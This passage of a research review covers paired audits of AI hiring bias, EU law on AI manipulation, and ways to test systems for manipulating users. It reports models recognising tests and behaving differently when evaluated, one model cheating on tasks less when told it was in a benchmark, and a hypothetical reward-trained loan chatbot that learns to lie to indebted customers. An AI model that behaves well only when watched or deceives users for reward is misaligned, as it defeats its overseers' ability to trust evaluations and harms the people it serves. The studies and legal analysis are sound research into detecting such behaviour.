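They also planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings to see whether their method would find them. The method estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the smaller estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The method can therefore detect large disparities, but not ones as small as those in dispute.

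These margins come from an earlier study and don't indicate how much bias is acceptable. US and British law make no exception for small amounts of direct racial discrimination, so a regulator might want a much narrower margin, which would require many more requests.

### When a model recognises the test

Four applications that are identical except for names associated with four racial groups look like a test of bias. If a model recognizes that it is being tested (test recognition), it might behave better than it does with real applicants.

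To measure whether models recognized a fairness test, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests in a new session and asked what the request was for. The models identified every transparent ranking as a fairness test when the question was multiple-choice, and 89% of these rankings when they answered in their own words.

The share of disguised rankings that the models identified as fairness tests depended on how the researchers asked. In the multiple-choice version, the models called 70% of them fairness tests, but they said the same of 74% of placebo rankings, which contained no demographic comparison. The list of options had evidently suggested the answer. When the models answered in their own words, they identified only 2% of the disguised rankings as tests. Vohra and Ravikiran treat 2% and 70% as lower and upper limits.

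The models also ranked all four applications equal in every transparent test. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The instructions allowed ties, and a tie is a reasonable answer when the applications have the same merits, so the equal rankings provide no evidence about whether the models were hiding a preference.

Models also often recognise other kinds of test. The UK's AI Security Institute, which examines models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. These evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, so the figure does not show how often the model would recognise a test of hiring bias.

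A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real tasks. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its success rate. The rate did change significantly when the model was told what the test measured, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved it in opposite directions. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use.

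A newer model gave a different result in a small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of attempts with the line, down from 34% without it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The line also gave a clue about what the test measured, so the result may be consistent with OpenAI's. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

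Neither study involved job applicants. But if models behave differently because they know a test's purpose, tests of names are especially vulnerable, because a model that sees four CVs identical except for the names can easily guess the purpose. The evidence on this is mixed. Lukk found disparities several times larger when the test was disguised. However, Kondapally and colleagues found that bias against African American English generally grew when models saw both versions of a text together, which should have made the test more obvious. A finding of no bias may still be true when the model recognises the test, but it is weak evidence of how the model treats real applicants.

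### Why some studies still find bias

Keita and colleagues found that language models consistently estimated higher salaries for men. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous CVs, one for every combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary for each version. Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. For comparison, EU law requires a joint pay assessment when an employer cannot justify a pay gap of 5% or more between women and men in the same category of workers.

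The male and female versions also used different descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, because people often describe men and women this way. To separate the effect of these words from that of the name, the researchers took 300 CVs and combined each name line, which included the title and pronouns, with each set of descriptive words. The table shows how much the estimated salary rose when either the name line or the descriptive words changed from female to male and the other stayed the same. Results marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

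| Model | Name line, recruiter | Descriptive words, recruiter | Name line, senior expert | Descriptive words, senior expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (n.s.) | 1.03% | −0.19% (n.s.) | 1.49% |
| DeepSeek | 1.47% | 1.03% | 0.45% (n.s.) | 1.51% |
| Llama | 1.33% | 2.34% | 1.99% | 1.68% |
| Mistral | 1.19% | 2.48% | 0.47% (n.s.) | 2.85% |

The descriptive words mattered in every case, while the name line mattered in only half. A test that changed only names would have missed much of the gap. But a phrase such as "technical lead" may reflect a person's experience, so a model that responds to it is not necessarily discriminating.

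Different signals of the same characteristic can give opposite results, as dialect and names did in Törnberg's study. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes work by Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts and found that the size and direction of the apparent bias depended on which cue signalled the group. Names also carry information about class and education, and a model may not associate them with the group the auditor intends. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the ethnic group in a sample of complete CVs, they correctly identified nearly all the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions but only 8% of the White ones, for which they mostly answered that they could not tell.

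Differences between models explain some of the disagreement. Keita and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and three open-weight models, while Vohra and Ravikiran tested much newer ones. Race differences also varied by model. For the ordinary recruiter, 19 of 30 comparisons between ethnic groups were significant for GPT-3.5 and none for Llama.

The results also depend on the prompt. Vohra and Ravikiran used a minimal prompt, and rewording the instructions made no difference. But Karvonen and Marks found much larger gaps after they added realistic details about the employer. Keita and colleagues found that telling a model to base the salary on the name alone usually widened the gap between men and women, although the model still received the whole CV. That instruction may lead the model to rely on the name, so the result does not represent normal use.

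Finally, the result can depend on the task. Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 advanced women more often than men, while the DeepSeek model in Keita and colleagues' study estimated higher salaries for men. The studies may have used different versions, but a model could also favour women in one decision and men in another. Keita and colleagues cite a study of implicit associations by Bai and colleagues (2025), in which models that passed direct tests of bias still showed stereotypes when comparing two candidates.

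An average can also hide differences within a group. Suppose a tool scores senior women 0.2 points above senior men, and junior women 0.2 points below junior men. If there are equal numbers of each, the average gap is zero, but every junior woman is at a disadvantage. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 172,800 combinations of invented freelancers and projects from a French-language marketplace. Names that suggested a woman or an Arab man made little difference on average, but the model weighted merits such as skills and experience differently for different groups.

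Roy and colleagues found that Indian surnames associated with protected castes and tribes had no significant effect on CV scores overall, but scores for individual CVs sometimes differed sharply. One model scored the same weakened CV 55 under the name Pooja Nadar, whose surname is in the protected category, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. These differences may be due to chance, because the researchers selected such cases from many combinations after the scoring, and in other cases the protected surname scored higher.

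All these studies tested general-purpose models with the researchers' own prompts. Commercial products such as Workday's screening software, which is the subject of a US class action, may use different models and instructions, so the findings may not apply to them.

### Do a model's stated reasons reveal the bias?

The evidence suggests that employers can rarely find discrimination by reading a tool's explanations. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 did not mention race or sex.

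Keita and colleagues also asked the models to write a short recommendation for each candidate, and counted adjectives that suggested warmth or assertiveness. With the descriptive words held constant, changing the name line had a significant effect in only one of 16 comparisons, where the recommendation for the man contained fewer assertive adjectives. Someone reading the recommendations would therefore have seen little difference between the candidates, although three of the four models, acting as an ordinary recruiter, had given the man a higher salary. The models wrote the recommendations in separate requests, so the recommendations were not explanations of the salary.

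Roy and colleagues found that language models' decisions often did not match their stated reasons in tests where users or applicants tried to influence the outcome. Some of these mismatches occurred even when the decision stayed the same.

Stated reasons can still help to prove discrimination. If a model writes that it rejected an applicant because of her age, that is strong evidence, but the employer learns very little if the model doesn't mention age. Comparing the explanations for two copies of a CV that differ only in the name is more useful. "Lacks leadership experience" may be a fair description of a candidate, but it points to a double standard if it appears only in the explanation for the copy with a woman's name.

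### How to run a sound paired test

No single test settles whether a tool is biased, but an auditor can avoid the main errors in these studies with the following steps.

1. Test the tool as the employer uses it, with the same model version, instructions, output format and cut-off. Vohra and Ravikiran stress that passing a test in one format does not certify a tool for another. The auditor should repeat the test when the provider changes the model.

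2. Choose the main comparison, the margin and the correction for multiple tests before collecting data, then work out how many pairs are necessary. If a tool gives different answers in 5% of pairs, an auditor needs about 3,900 independent pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gap. Detecting a gap of half a point takes about 15,700.

3. Use realistic applications of varying quality, including many close to the cut-off. An excellent candidate may pass under any name, so a test with only excellent candidates can miss a bias that affects borderline ones.

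4. Use many names for each group, and add other signals such as dialect, memberships or disability-related awards. Change one signal at a time before combining them, and check that people or models recognise the intended group. Removing names from CVs does not make these tests unnecessary, because a model may still infer ethnicity from the rest of the text. Whether that affects its decisions is a separate matter, as *Beyond the Name* (2026) cautions.

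5. Give every application names from every group, and rotate the order of candidates in a ranking. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's own checks, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower after a change of wording. They had simply received weaker applications, and the difference almost vanished when the researchers compared the same applications.

6. Disguise ranking tests by mixing applications of different quality, and include placebo rankings without a demographic comparison. To measure recognition, ask the model about the purpose of the request in an open question, since multiple-choice options can suggest the answer.

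7. Check that the tool responds to differences that should matter. In one of Roy and colleagues' tests, the model MiniMax-M3 lowered a software engineer's average score from 72 to 59.5 after the CV lost three required qualifications, but it still shortlisted the candidate every time. A yes-or-no test that misses such a large change would probably also miss the effect of a name, so the auditor should record scores as well if the tool produces them.

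8. Submit some identical applications twice under the same name to measure random variation. In Hoffmann and colleagues' study, scores varied between three runs for about 2.5% of the combinations. Name changes that alter decisions no more often than this kind of repetition are not evidence of bias.

9. Report the gap with its interval, the number of pairs that favoured each group, and whether the data exclude the margin. Break the results down by model, group and level of qualification, so that opposite effects do not cancel out.

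## When does influence by an AI system become unlawful manipulation?

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is the main rule against manipulation by AI systems. It applies only where significant harm results or is likely, so much of what philosophers would call manipulation falls outside it. Consumer law prohibits some of the rest.

### Three philosophical accounts

Philosophers generally agree that manipulation differs from both rational persuasion and force, but not on what makes an influence manipulative. Two invented examples show where they disagree. In the first, a debt charity's chatbot truthfully tells a man that he could lose his home if he keeps ignoring letters from a court. It describes a family who lost theirs, to worry him enough to open the letters. In the second, a shop's chatbot tells him that it will message him every ten minutes until he buys a phone, because repeated requests wear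 people down, and then does so.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue in *Online Manipulation* (2019) that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. By that definition, neither chatbot manipulates the man, because he can see what each is doing. The definition explains why people object to adverts based on data they didn't know a company held. But it also implies that a shop can stop manipulating its customers just by announcing its tactics.

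On a second account, from Sunstein's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), an influence is manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. Akbulut and colleagues use a definition of this kind in their experiments. The charity's chatbot is not manipulative on this account if fear can be part of good reasoning, since the man's fear draws his attention to a real danger. Someone who thinks of reasoning as calm deliberation might disagree. The shop's chatbot manipulates the man if it wears him down until he stops thinking about whether he needs a phone. But he might instead decide, rationally, that buying one is the easiest way to stop the messages.

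Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) offers a third account, in which a manipulator tries to give someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion. The charity's chatbot does not do this, because the man's fear fits his situation, but it would if the court letters were harmless. The shop's chatbot does it if it makes him treat a passing annoyance as a good reason to spend hundreds of euros. Noggle uses the manipulator's own standards to judge what counts as faulty, which makes the account hard to apply to software that has learnt a tactic without anyone intending it.

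The AI Act bans three kinds of technique rather than adopting a single account of manipulation. Subliminal techniques are hidden, manipulative ones undermine free choice, and deceptive ones create false beliefs. Recital 29 also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist, so disclosing a tactic is not a complete defence.

### The conditions of the ban, applied to a loan chatbot

Suppose a lender in the EU buys a chatbot to sell loans. The provider trained the chatbot by rewarding it each time a customer accepted an offer. It has learnt to falsely tell customers who have missed card payments that their offer ends at midnight and that bailiffs will call on Friday. One of these customers, who already owes €6,000, borrows €3,000 at 2.5% a month and will have to repay about €4,026 over two years.

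Article 5(1) contains two relevant bans, of which point (a) concerns harmful techniques and point (b) concerns the exploitation of vulnerable people. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how it interprets them. For either ban to apply, someone must supply or use an AI system, as both the provider and the lender do here. All the other conditions must also be met, with a plausible causal link between them.

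Point (a) requires a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The false deadline and the invented visit from bailiffs are deceptive. They count even though nobody told the chatbot to lie, because the European Commission includes techniques that a system learns from its training data or adopts because they improve its performance. A chatbot's ordinary factual errors usually don't count if the provider has warned users about them and added safeguards. The provider would find it difficult to argue that these false statements are ordinary errors, since they follow a pattern that increases sales.

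Point (b) requires the system to exploit a vulnerability due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation", through any technique. The guidelines mention over-indebtedness as a temporary situation that may qualify. One of their examples is an algorithm that directs adverts for predatory financial products at people in low-income postcodes who are in dire financial difficulty. The loan chatbot might therefore breach point (b) by taking advantage of customers' desperation, even if everything it told them were true.

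Both points then require the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. Either is enough, so the provider cannot defend itself by proving that it only wanted to build a helpful sales assistant. According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the original proposal covered only systems intended to change behaviour, and legislators later extended it to systems that have that effect.

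Under point (a), distortion means that the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes a decision they would not otherwise have made. A customer who believes that bailiffs are coming on Friday cannot properly compare the loan with alternatives, such as asking creditors for more time. The European Commission borrows its test from consumer law and considers the average member of the targeted group, in this case people in debt. For highly personalised messages, an authority can consider a particular individual instead. The distortion need not have happened yet if there is enough evidence that it is likely. Point (b) does not mention impaired decision-making, because the people it protects are presumed to be less able to resist already.

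The last condition is significant harm, which must have happened or be reasonably likely. It can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Act sets no minimum sum, so an authority would consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Interest of €1,026 might be a nuisance to a wealthy customer, but it could push someone who has already missed payments into default. An authority would also consider whether the provider or the lender could have foreseen the harm and what they did to prevent it. A provider that had tested the chatbot for false deadlines and blocked them would have a better defence than one that had only counted sales.

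The chatbot therefore probably meets the conditions of both points. Where both seem to apply, the guidelines recommend using the one that fits the dominant aspect of the case. Point (b) probably fits better here, because the chatbot gives its false warnings only to people in financial difficulty. If it gave them to every customer, point (a) would fit better. If it sold only €50 loans with a €3 fee, it would probably breach neither.

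### The line with lawful persuasion

According to the European Commission, persuasion can appeal to emotions as well as reason, but its aims are open, its information is accurate and people are free to evaluate what they are told. A loan chatbot that sympathises with a customer's money problems is still persuading if it states the full cost and makes clear that it is there to sell loans, even if the customer later regrets borrowing.

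Under the guidelines, a company that uses software to analyse customers' emotions with their knowledge, in order to support them better, is persuading them, while one that does so secretly, in order to offer products at higher prices when customers are most likely to buy, is manipulating them. Consent can also matter, so a language course may use subliminal techniques to help people learn faster if they understand this and freely agree to it.

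The guidelines also state that manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense, while persuasion aligns the interests of both. This is a weaker test, because an honest salesperson also profits from a sale and a system can manipulate people for their own good. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that helps users stop smoking. Although it uses subliminal techniques, it falls outside the ban because significant harm is unlikely.

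Under this approach, the debt charity's honest warning is lawful persuasion. The shop's persistent chatbot is harder to classify, because the man knows about the tactic but may be unable to resist it. Buying an unwanted phone is unlikely to count as significant harm, so the AI Act probably permits the tactic. But the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans persistent and unwanted sales messages in all circumstances, with a narrow exception for enforcing contracts. It also bans false claims that an offer is available only for a very limited time.

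### Race, sex and religion

Point (b) does not name race, sex or religion, all of which appear in equality law. According to the guidelines, people in the listed groups generally have less capacity to recognise or resist exploitation. Legislators may have been reluctant to imply the same about women or an ethnic group.

The omission is only partial, because Recital 29 lists ethnic and religious minorities, along with people in extreme poverty, as examples of people in a specific social or economic situation. A system that exploits a minority's insecure position may therefore breach point (b). Being a woman is not in itself such a situation. Loneliness is not one either, because anyone can experience it. However, the European Commission notes that point (a) may cover a system that exploits loneliness.

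Suppose that the lender's chatbot infers from customers' browsing that they are Muslim, and falsely tells them that an ordinary loan with interest complies with Islamic rules. Several laws could apply:

| Law | What an authority or claimant would have to show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, point (a) | A deceptive technique, material distortion and significant harm | All the conditions must be met |
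| Consumer law | A misleading or aggressive practice likely to change an average consumer's decision | It covers only dealings between businesses and consumers |
| Data protection law | Unfair use of personal data, or use of data on religion without explicit consent or another exception | Sex is not among the specially protected types of data |
| Equality law | Worse treatment, or an unjustified disadvantage, because of a protected characteristic | Influencing every group in the same way is not discrimination |

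Consumer law is probably the easiest route, because the lender's claim is false and nobody has to prove significant harm. Data protection law would help if the lender had told no lies but had used customers' religion to decide whom to pressure. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that European data protection authorities also treat manipulative design and nudging as breaches of the duty to process data fairly.

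Equality law would matter most if Muslim customers also received worse terms. The EU's equality directives do not cover religion outside work. However, since 20 November 2026, a separate directive on consumer credit has required member states to ensure that the conditions for obtaining credit do not discriminate on any ground in Article 21 of the Charter, including religion.

Discrimination can amount to exploitation under point (b). Under the guidelines, a system is exploitative if its provider or deployer knows that it unlawfully discriminates against people in a specific social or economic situation, knows that significant harm is likely and does nothing to correct it. A system is not exploitative merely because biased training data lead it to disadvantage poorer people. Targeting people through a proxy such as their postcode can also count as exploitation, but targeting them by phone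 model or city size does not, because such details do not identify a specific vulnerable group.

### Texas and other rules

Texas defines manipulation by its aim rather than its method. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" someone to harm themselves, harm another person or commit a crime. A violation requires neither deception nor proof that anyone was harmed, so the clause could apply to a chatbot designed to argue openly for suicide. It does not cover the loan chatbot, even if customers lose a lot of money.

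The intent requirement also limits the clause. If a companion chatbot learns to encourage self-harm because this keeps users talking, the company can argue that it never intended that. Under the AI Act, the effect could be enough. An earlier Texas bill, HB 1709, contained a ban very similar to point (a), but the legislature passed the narrower version. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and companies first have 60 days to correct a violation.

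The loan chatbot would be more likely to break US federal consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Small losses to many people can add up to substantial injury. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the Federal Trade Commission's claims that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without proper consent and made it hard to cancel.

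The EU has separate rules for the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. McNeil (2026) reports in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that these developers must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harmful manipulation. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. The rules apply to the developer of the underlying model, even if another company turns it into a loan chatbot.

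### Guidelines and enforcement up to December 2026

The guidelines date from February 2025, and no later version has replaced them. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, a press release of 2 December 2026, describes new draft guidelines on sexual images as a complement to the existing ones. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what Article 5 means. The marked-up Act published by Osborne Clarke shows that the amendments of July 2026 did not change the wording of points (a) and (b).

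The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but the enforcement rules apply only from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). When the report came out in May 2026, member states were still choosing the authorities that would enforce the bans. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, was among the first to act, and announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices. No authority appears to have fined a company under point (a) or (b) so far, so nobody knows how much harm an authority or court will consider significant.

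In the same report, the European Commission considered whether to extend the bans. Most member states saw no need yet, mainly because they had little experience of enforcing the existing ones. Slightly more than 10% of the 547 responses to a public consultation proposed new prohibitions. The Commission counted everyone who left the question blank as satisfied with the current list, so the result is weak evidence of support for that list. The Commission concluded that Article 5 already covers the most harmful manipulative interfaces and addictive designs. It also decided to monitor companion chatbots and AI systems for debt collection, which energy, telecom and financial companies increasingly use.

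### Is the harm threshold too high?

Critics argue that the threshold lets companies manipulate people as long as each person loses little. If a chatbot tricks a million customers into paying €5 each, the company gains €5 million. The number of victims is relevant, but the European Commission also requires the effects on individuals to be significant in each case, and a loss of €5 rarely is. Some harms are also hard to express as injury or financial loss. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of political targeting based on people's profiles, which could affect them significantly without causing "significant harm" under the Act.

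One argument against a lower threshold is that it would catch ordinary advertising. A price of €9.99 instead of €10 exploits how people read numbers and leads some of them to buy. Few people would want a regulator to fine a shop up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for this. The Commission argues that the bans should be interpreted narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines.

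This reply is only partly convincing, because point (a) also requires that a technique appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. That condition excludes most advertising, such as a price of €9.99. EU consumer law also has no threshold of significant harm, and ordinary advertising has continued under it for almost two decades. But consumer law has lower maximum fines than Article 5, and it lists specific banned tactics, so companies can more easily tell what to avoid. Removing the harm condition from the AI Act without also lowering the fines would expose companies to very large fines based on a regulator's view of what counts as an informed decision.

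The criticism also leaves out how much manipulation other laws already prohibit. The loan chatbot's false deadline is illegal in the EU even if the customer loses nothing. Other laws cover less manipulation outside commerce. If a campaign group's free chatbot misleads voters about a candidate, consumer law generally does not apply, and the harm to any one voter is hard to identify. Rules on political advertising and data protection cover only some such cases.

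Legislators could close part of this gap by banning particular tactics instead of lowering the threshold for all manipulation. The EU did something similar in July 2026, when it banned AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Authorities do not have to prove significant harm or distorted behaviour under that ban, because the Act describes the prohibited content precisely. A similar ban could cover secretly reading people's emotions to time a sales pitch. However, a system trained to maximise sales may find a tactic that the law does not ban.

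## How can a system be tested for manipulating its users?

Testers can score a system's answers for manipulative cues, have the system talk to simulated users, or run a randomised experiment with people. Only the experiment measures whether the system changes what people believe or do. Most tests have covered users in general. The evidence on particular groups is mainly about people who are distressed or short of money, and there is little on older or disabled people.

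### Scoring a model's answers

The cheapest test is to send a model a fixed set of messages and count the answers that contain a manipulative tactic. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of behaviour, including promoting the developer's own products, posing as the user's friend, and changing the meaning of a text that the user wanted summarised. Other language models judged the answers. On average, the 14 models tested showed such behaviour in 48% of their answers, and the rates for individual models ranged from 30% to 61%.

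The prompts are designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the 48% does not estimate how often it occurs in ordinary use. The figure also depends on what counts as a dark pattern. One of the six categories is willingness to produce misinformation or advice on committing crimes, which can harm people but does not manipulate the user. *DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the benchmark to 24 subcategories in Chinese and English and tested nearly 40 models.

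Invented prompts may also differ from what people write. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from a public collection of real messages to ChatGPT. The researchers looked for opening messages to which ChatGPT had replied in ways that encourage intimacy, dependence or long conversations, such as claiming to have feelings or offering itself as a substitute for friends. They found 322 suitable messages and added 647 more by using language models to rewrite others. They then tested whether 26 models made the same kinds of mistake.

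xAI's Grok-3 did worst, failing 67.3% of the checks, and Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, did best, failing 13.8%. GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%. These rates also overstate how common the problem is, because the researchers chose messages on which older models had failed. Huang and colleagues note that a failed check marks a behaviour that earlier research links to risk, not a demonstrated harm. Some checks are only loosely related to manipulation, such as whether a model says "we" as if it were human.

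Scoring single answers can miss behaviour that appears later in a conversation. Huang and colleagues also used 229 longer conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply had been harmless. All 15 models tested both ways failed at least one check in a larger share of these conversations than of the opening messages. Part of the increase arises because a model has more chances to fail in a longer conversation.

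### Conversations with simulated users

To test longer conversations cheaply, researchers have one language model play the user while another acts as the assistant. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave the simulated users weaknesses and a difficult decision. One user, for example, was about to retire, knew little about finance and had to choose between a safe deposit and a riskier investment. Each of 13 models held 1,000 four-turn conversations, and a judge model scored them for 15 manipulative tactics and for how well the simulated user resisted. Users resisted less in more manipulative conversations, with a correlation of −0.89 between the two scores.

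This correlation probably overstates the effect on real people. It compares averages for each model and type of scenario, which removes most of the variation between individual conversations. Versions of GPT-4o also both played the user and judged the result. A judge that rates a conversation as manipulative may be more likely to rate the user as having given in, and a simulated user may give in because the model predicts that such a person would.

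Simulated users are more useful for finding out what a product does, since outsiders usually cannot see the instructions that, for example, a companion app gives its model. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers had GPT chat with six such apps and then say goodbye. They collected 200 farewell replies from each app and identified six manipulative tactics, such as suggesting that the user's departure would hurt the companion, pressing the user to answer a question, or carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye. This is direct evidence of how the apps respond, but not of whether a lonely person would stay longer as a result.

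### Google DeepMind's experiments with people

Akbulut and colleagues tested their company's model, Gemini 3 Pro, in the UK, the US and India, with separate studies of public policy, finance and health in each country. They randomly assigned about a third of participants to each of three conditions. In the first, they told the model to pursue a hidden goal by using particular manipulative cues. In the second, they gave it a hidden goal but did not mention the cues, and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. In the third, the control condition, participants read information cards.

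Participants who talked to the model exchanged at least five messages with it. One of the British policy studies, for example, was about whether the police should use live facial recognition. Afterwards, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a £3 bonus. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one, and could then ask to see an adviser and invest a real bonus. In health, they compared two food supplements, and could ask to consult an adviser or give up part of their bonus for a trial pack. The researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

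The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if it moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the end of the scale that the model or cards favoured, and as flipped if it crossed the midpoint. They reported the results as odds ratios. In finance, 316 participants who talked to the model told to manipulate strengthened their belief and 328 did not, which gives odds of 0.96. In the control group, 99 did and 489 did not, which gives odds of 0.20. The odds ratio is therefore 4.76. The shares who strengthened their belief were 49% and 17%, so the change was about 2.9 times as likely with the model, not almost five times as the odds ratio might suggest.

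In the table, 1 means no difference from the control group, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests.

| Outcome | Policy: told to manipulate | Policy: hidden goal only | Finance: told to manipulate | Finance: hidden goal only | Health: told to manipulate | Health: hidden goal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46* | 1.39* | 4.76* | 3.53* | 1.04 | 0.73* |
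| Belief flipped | 2.10* | 1.83* | 3.44* | 3.05* | 1.42* | 0.79 |
| Signed petition or asked for advice | 1.34* | 1.25* | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Gave or staked money | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.52* | 1.38* | 1.16 | 1.02 |

The model changed beliefs much more than it changed behaviour, and had the largest effect in finance. In health, the model with only a hidden goal strengthened fewer people's preferences than the cards did (50% compared with 58%). The cards may explain some of this difference between topics, because in the health studies they looked like reviews from other users and changed more beliefs than the cards in the policy studies did. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health. An odds ratio near 1 therefore doesn't prove that the model was harmless, since the control material may have been persuasive.

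Results for beliefs and behaviour can also conflict. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were more likely than British or American ones to sign up, seek advice or commit money, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. An auditor who measured only beliefs would have underestimated how often the Indian participants acted.

None of these outcomes shows that the model made people worse off, because someone could reasonably prefer either fund or either side of a policy debate. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) avoided this problem by offering participants two imaginary funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of participants who chose that fund by more than 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Telling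 participants that a bank with an interest in the sale had provided the chatbot did not change its influence.

Another approach is to choose at random which products a chatbot promotes. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then let 2,012 participants pick a book through a search engine or a chatbot. Because sponsorship was random, a preference for the sponsored books could not be due to their quality. The participants also made a real choice at little risk to themselves.

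### Why more cues did not mean more influence

Akbulut and colleagues checked the model's responses for eight kinds of manipulative cue, but only in the policy studies. The cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false urgency, false promises, pressure to conform, blaming or denigrating other groups, making participants doubt their surroundings, and making them doubt their own perception. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses when the researchers told the model to use them, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. If every response had the same independent chance of containing a cue, about 84% of five-response conversations would contain at least one in the first case, and about 37% in the second.

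Despite this difference, none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two conditions. Across all three topics, the conditions differed in only three of twelve comparisons. The studies may have missed a modest effect, but how often a system uses cues is a poor guide to how effectively it changes people's minds. Akbulut and colleagues therefore recommend testing both.

One explanation is that most of the influence came from the arguments. Hackenburg and others (2025) found that chatbots' political persuasiveness depended mainly on how much factual information their messages contained. A model can also persuade people by choosing which true facts to mention, and none of the eight cues captures this.

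*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among 233 participants. Some talked to a neutral assistant, some to one with a hidden aim, and others to one that also had a list of manipulative strategies. In scenarios about emotional problems, people moved to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral assistant, 42.3% with the hidden aim alone, and 41.5% with the strategies added. About 86% of those whose assistant had only the hidden aim still found it helpful, almost the same share as for the neutral one, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem.

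Some cues may put people off. In the DeepMind policy studies, participants were less likely to move towards the model's position when their conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to when they contained denigration of other groups or doubt about the participants' surroundings. In Yue and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, emotional blackmail was the cue most strongly linked to lower resistance. Real people may resent being made to feel guilty in a way that a simulated user does not.

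These are only correlations, and the cause could run the other way. A model may appeal to guilt because a participant is already resisting its arguments. To find out what a cue does, researchers have to control when it appears. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a way to do this in live conversations about planning a trip or preparing a presentation. The assistant uses a manipulative tactic at five fixed points in each conversation, and the participant has to make a choice after each one. If researchers also randomly assign who encounters a tactic, they can attribute a difference in choices to it.

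### How reliable is the automated judge?

Akbulut and colleagues used a language model as a judge to find the cues, because the study had too many responses for people to read. On clear examples labelled by outside experts, the judge was correct 94.8% of the time. It found 93.8% of the cues, and 92.8% of the responses it flagged contained one. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the clear examples without a cue. Wrong flags at that rate could account for half or more of the 8.8%. The rate of wrong flags in the study was probably lower, because the judge flagged only 1.9% of responses in simulated conversations where the tested model had no persuasive goal.

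On harder examples, which an earlier version of the judge had flagged, accuracy fell to 57.3%. The researchers also compared experts' labels with those of the judge and of ordinary people, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.15 between experts and the judge, and −0.046 between experts and ordinary people. Both figures are close to chance, so borderline cases may have no agreed answer for a judge to learn, though Akbulut and colleagues take the results as a sign that the judge captures something more stable than lay opinion.

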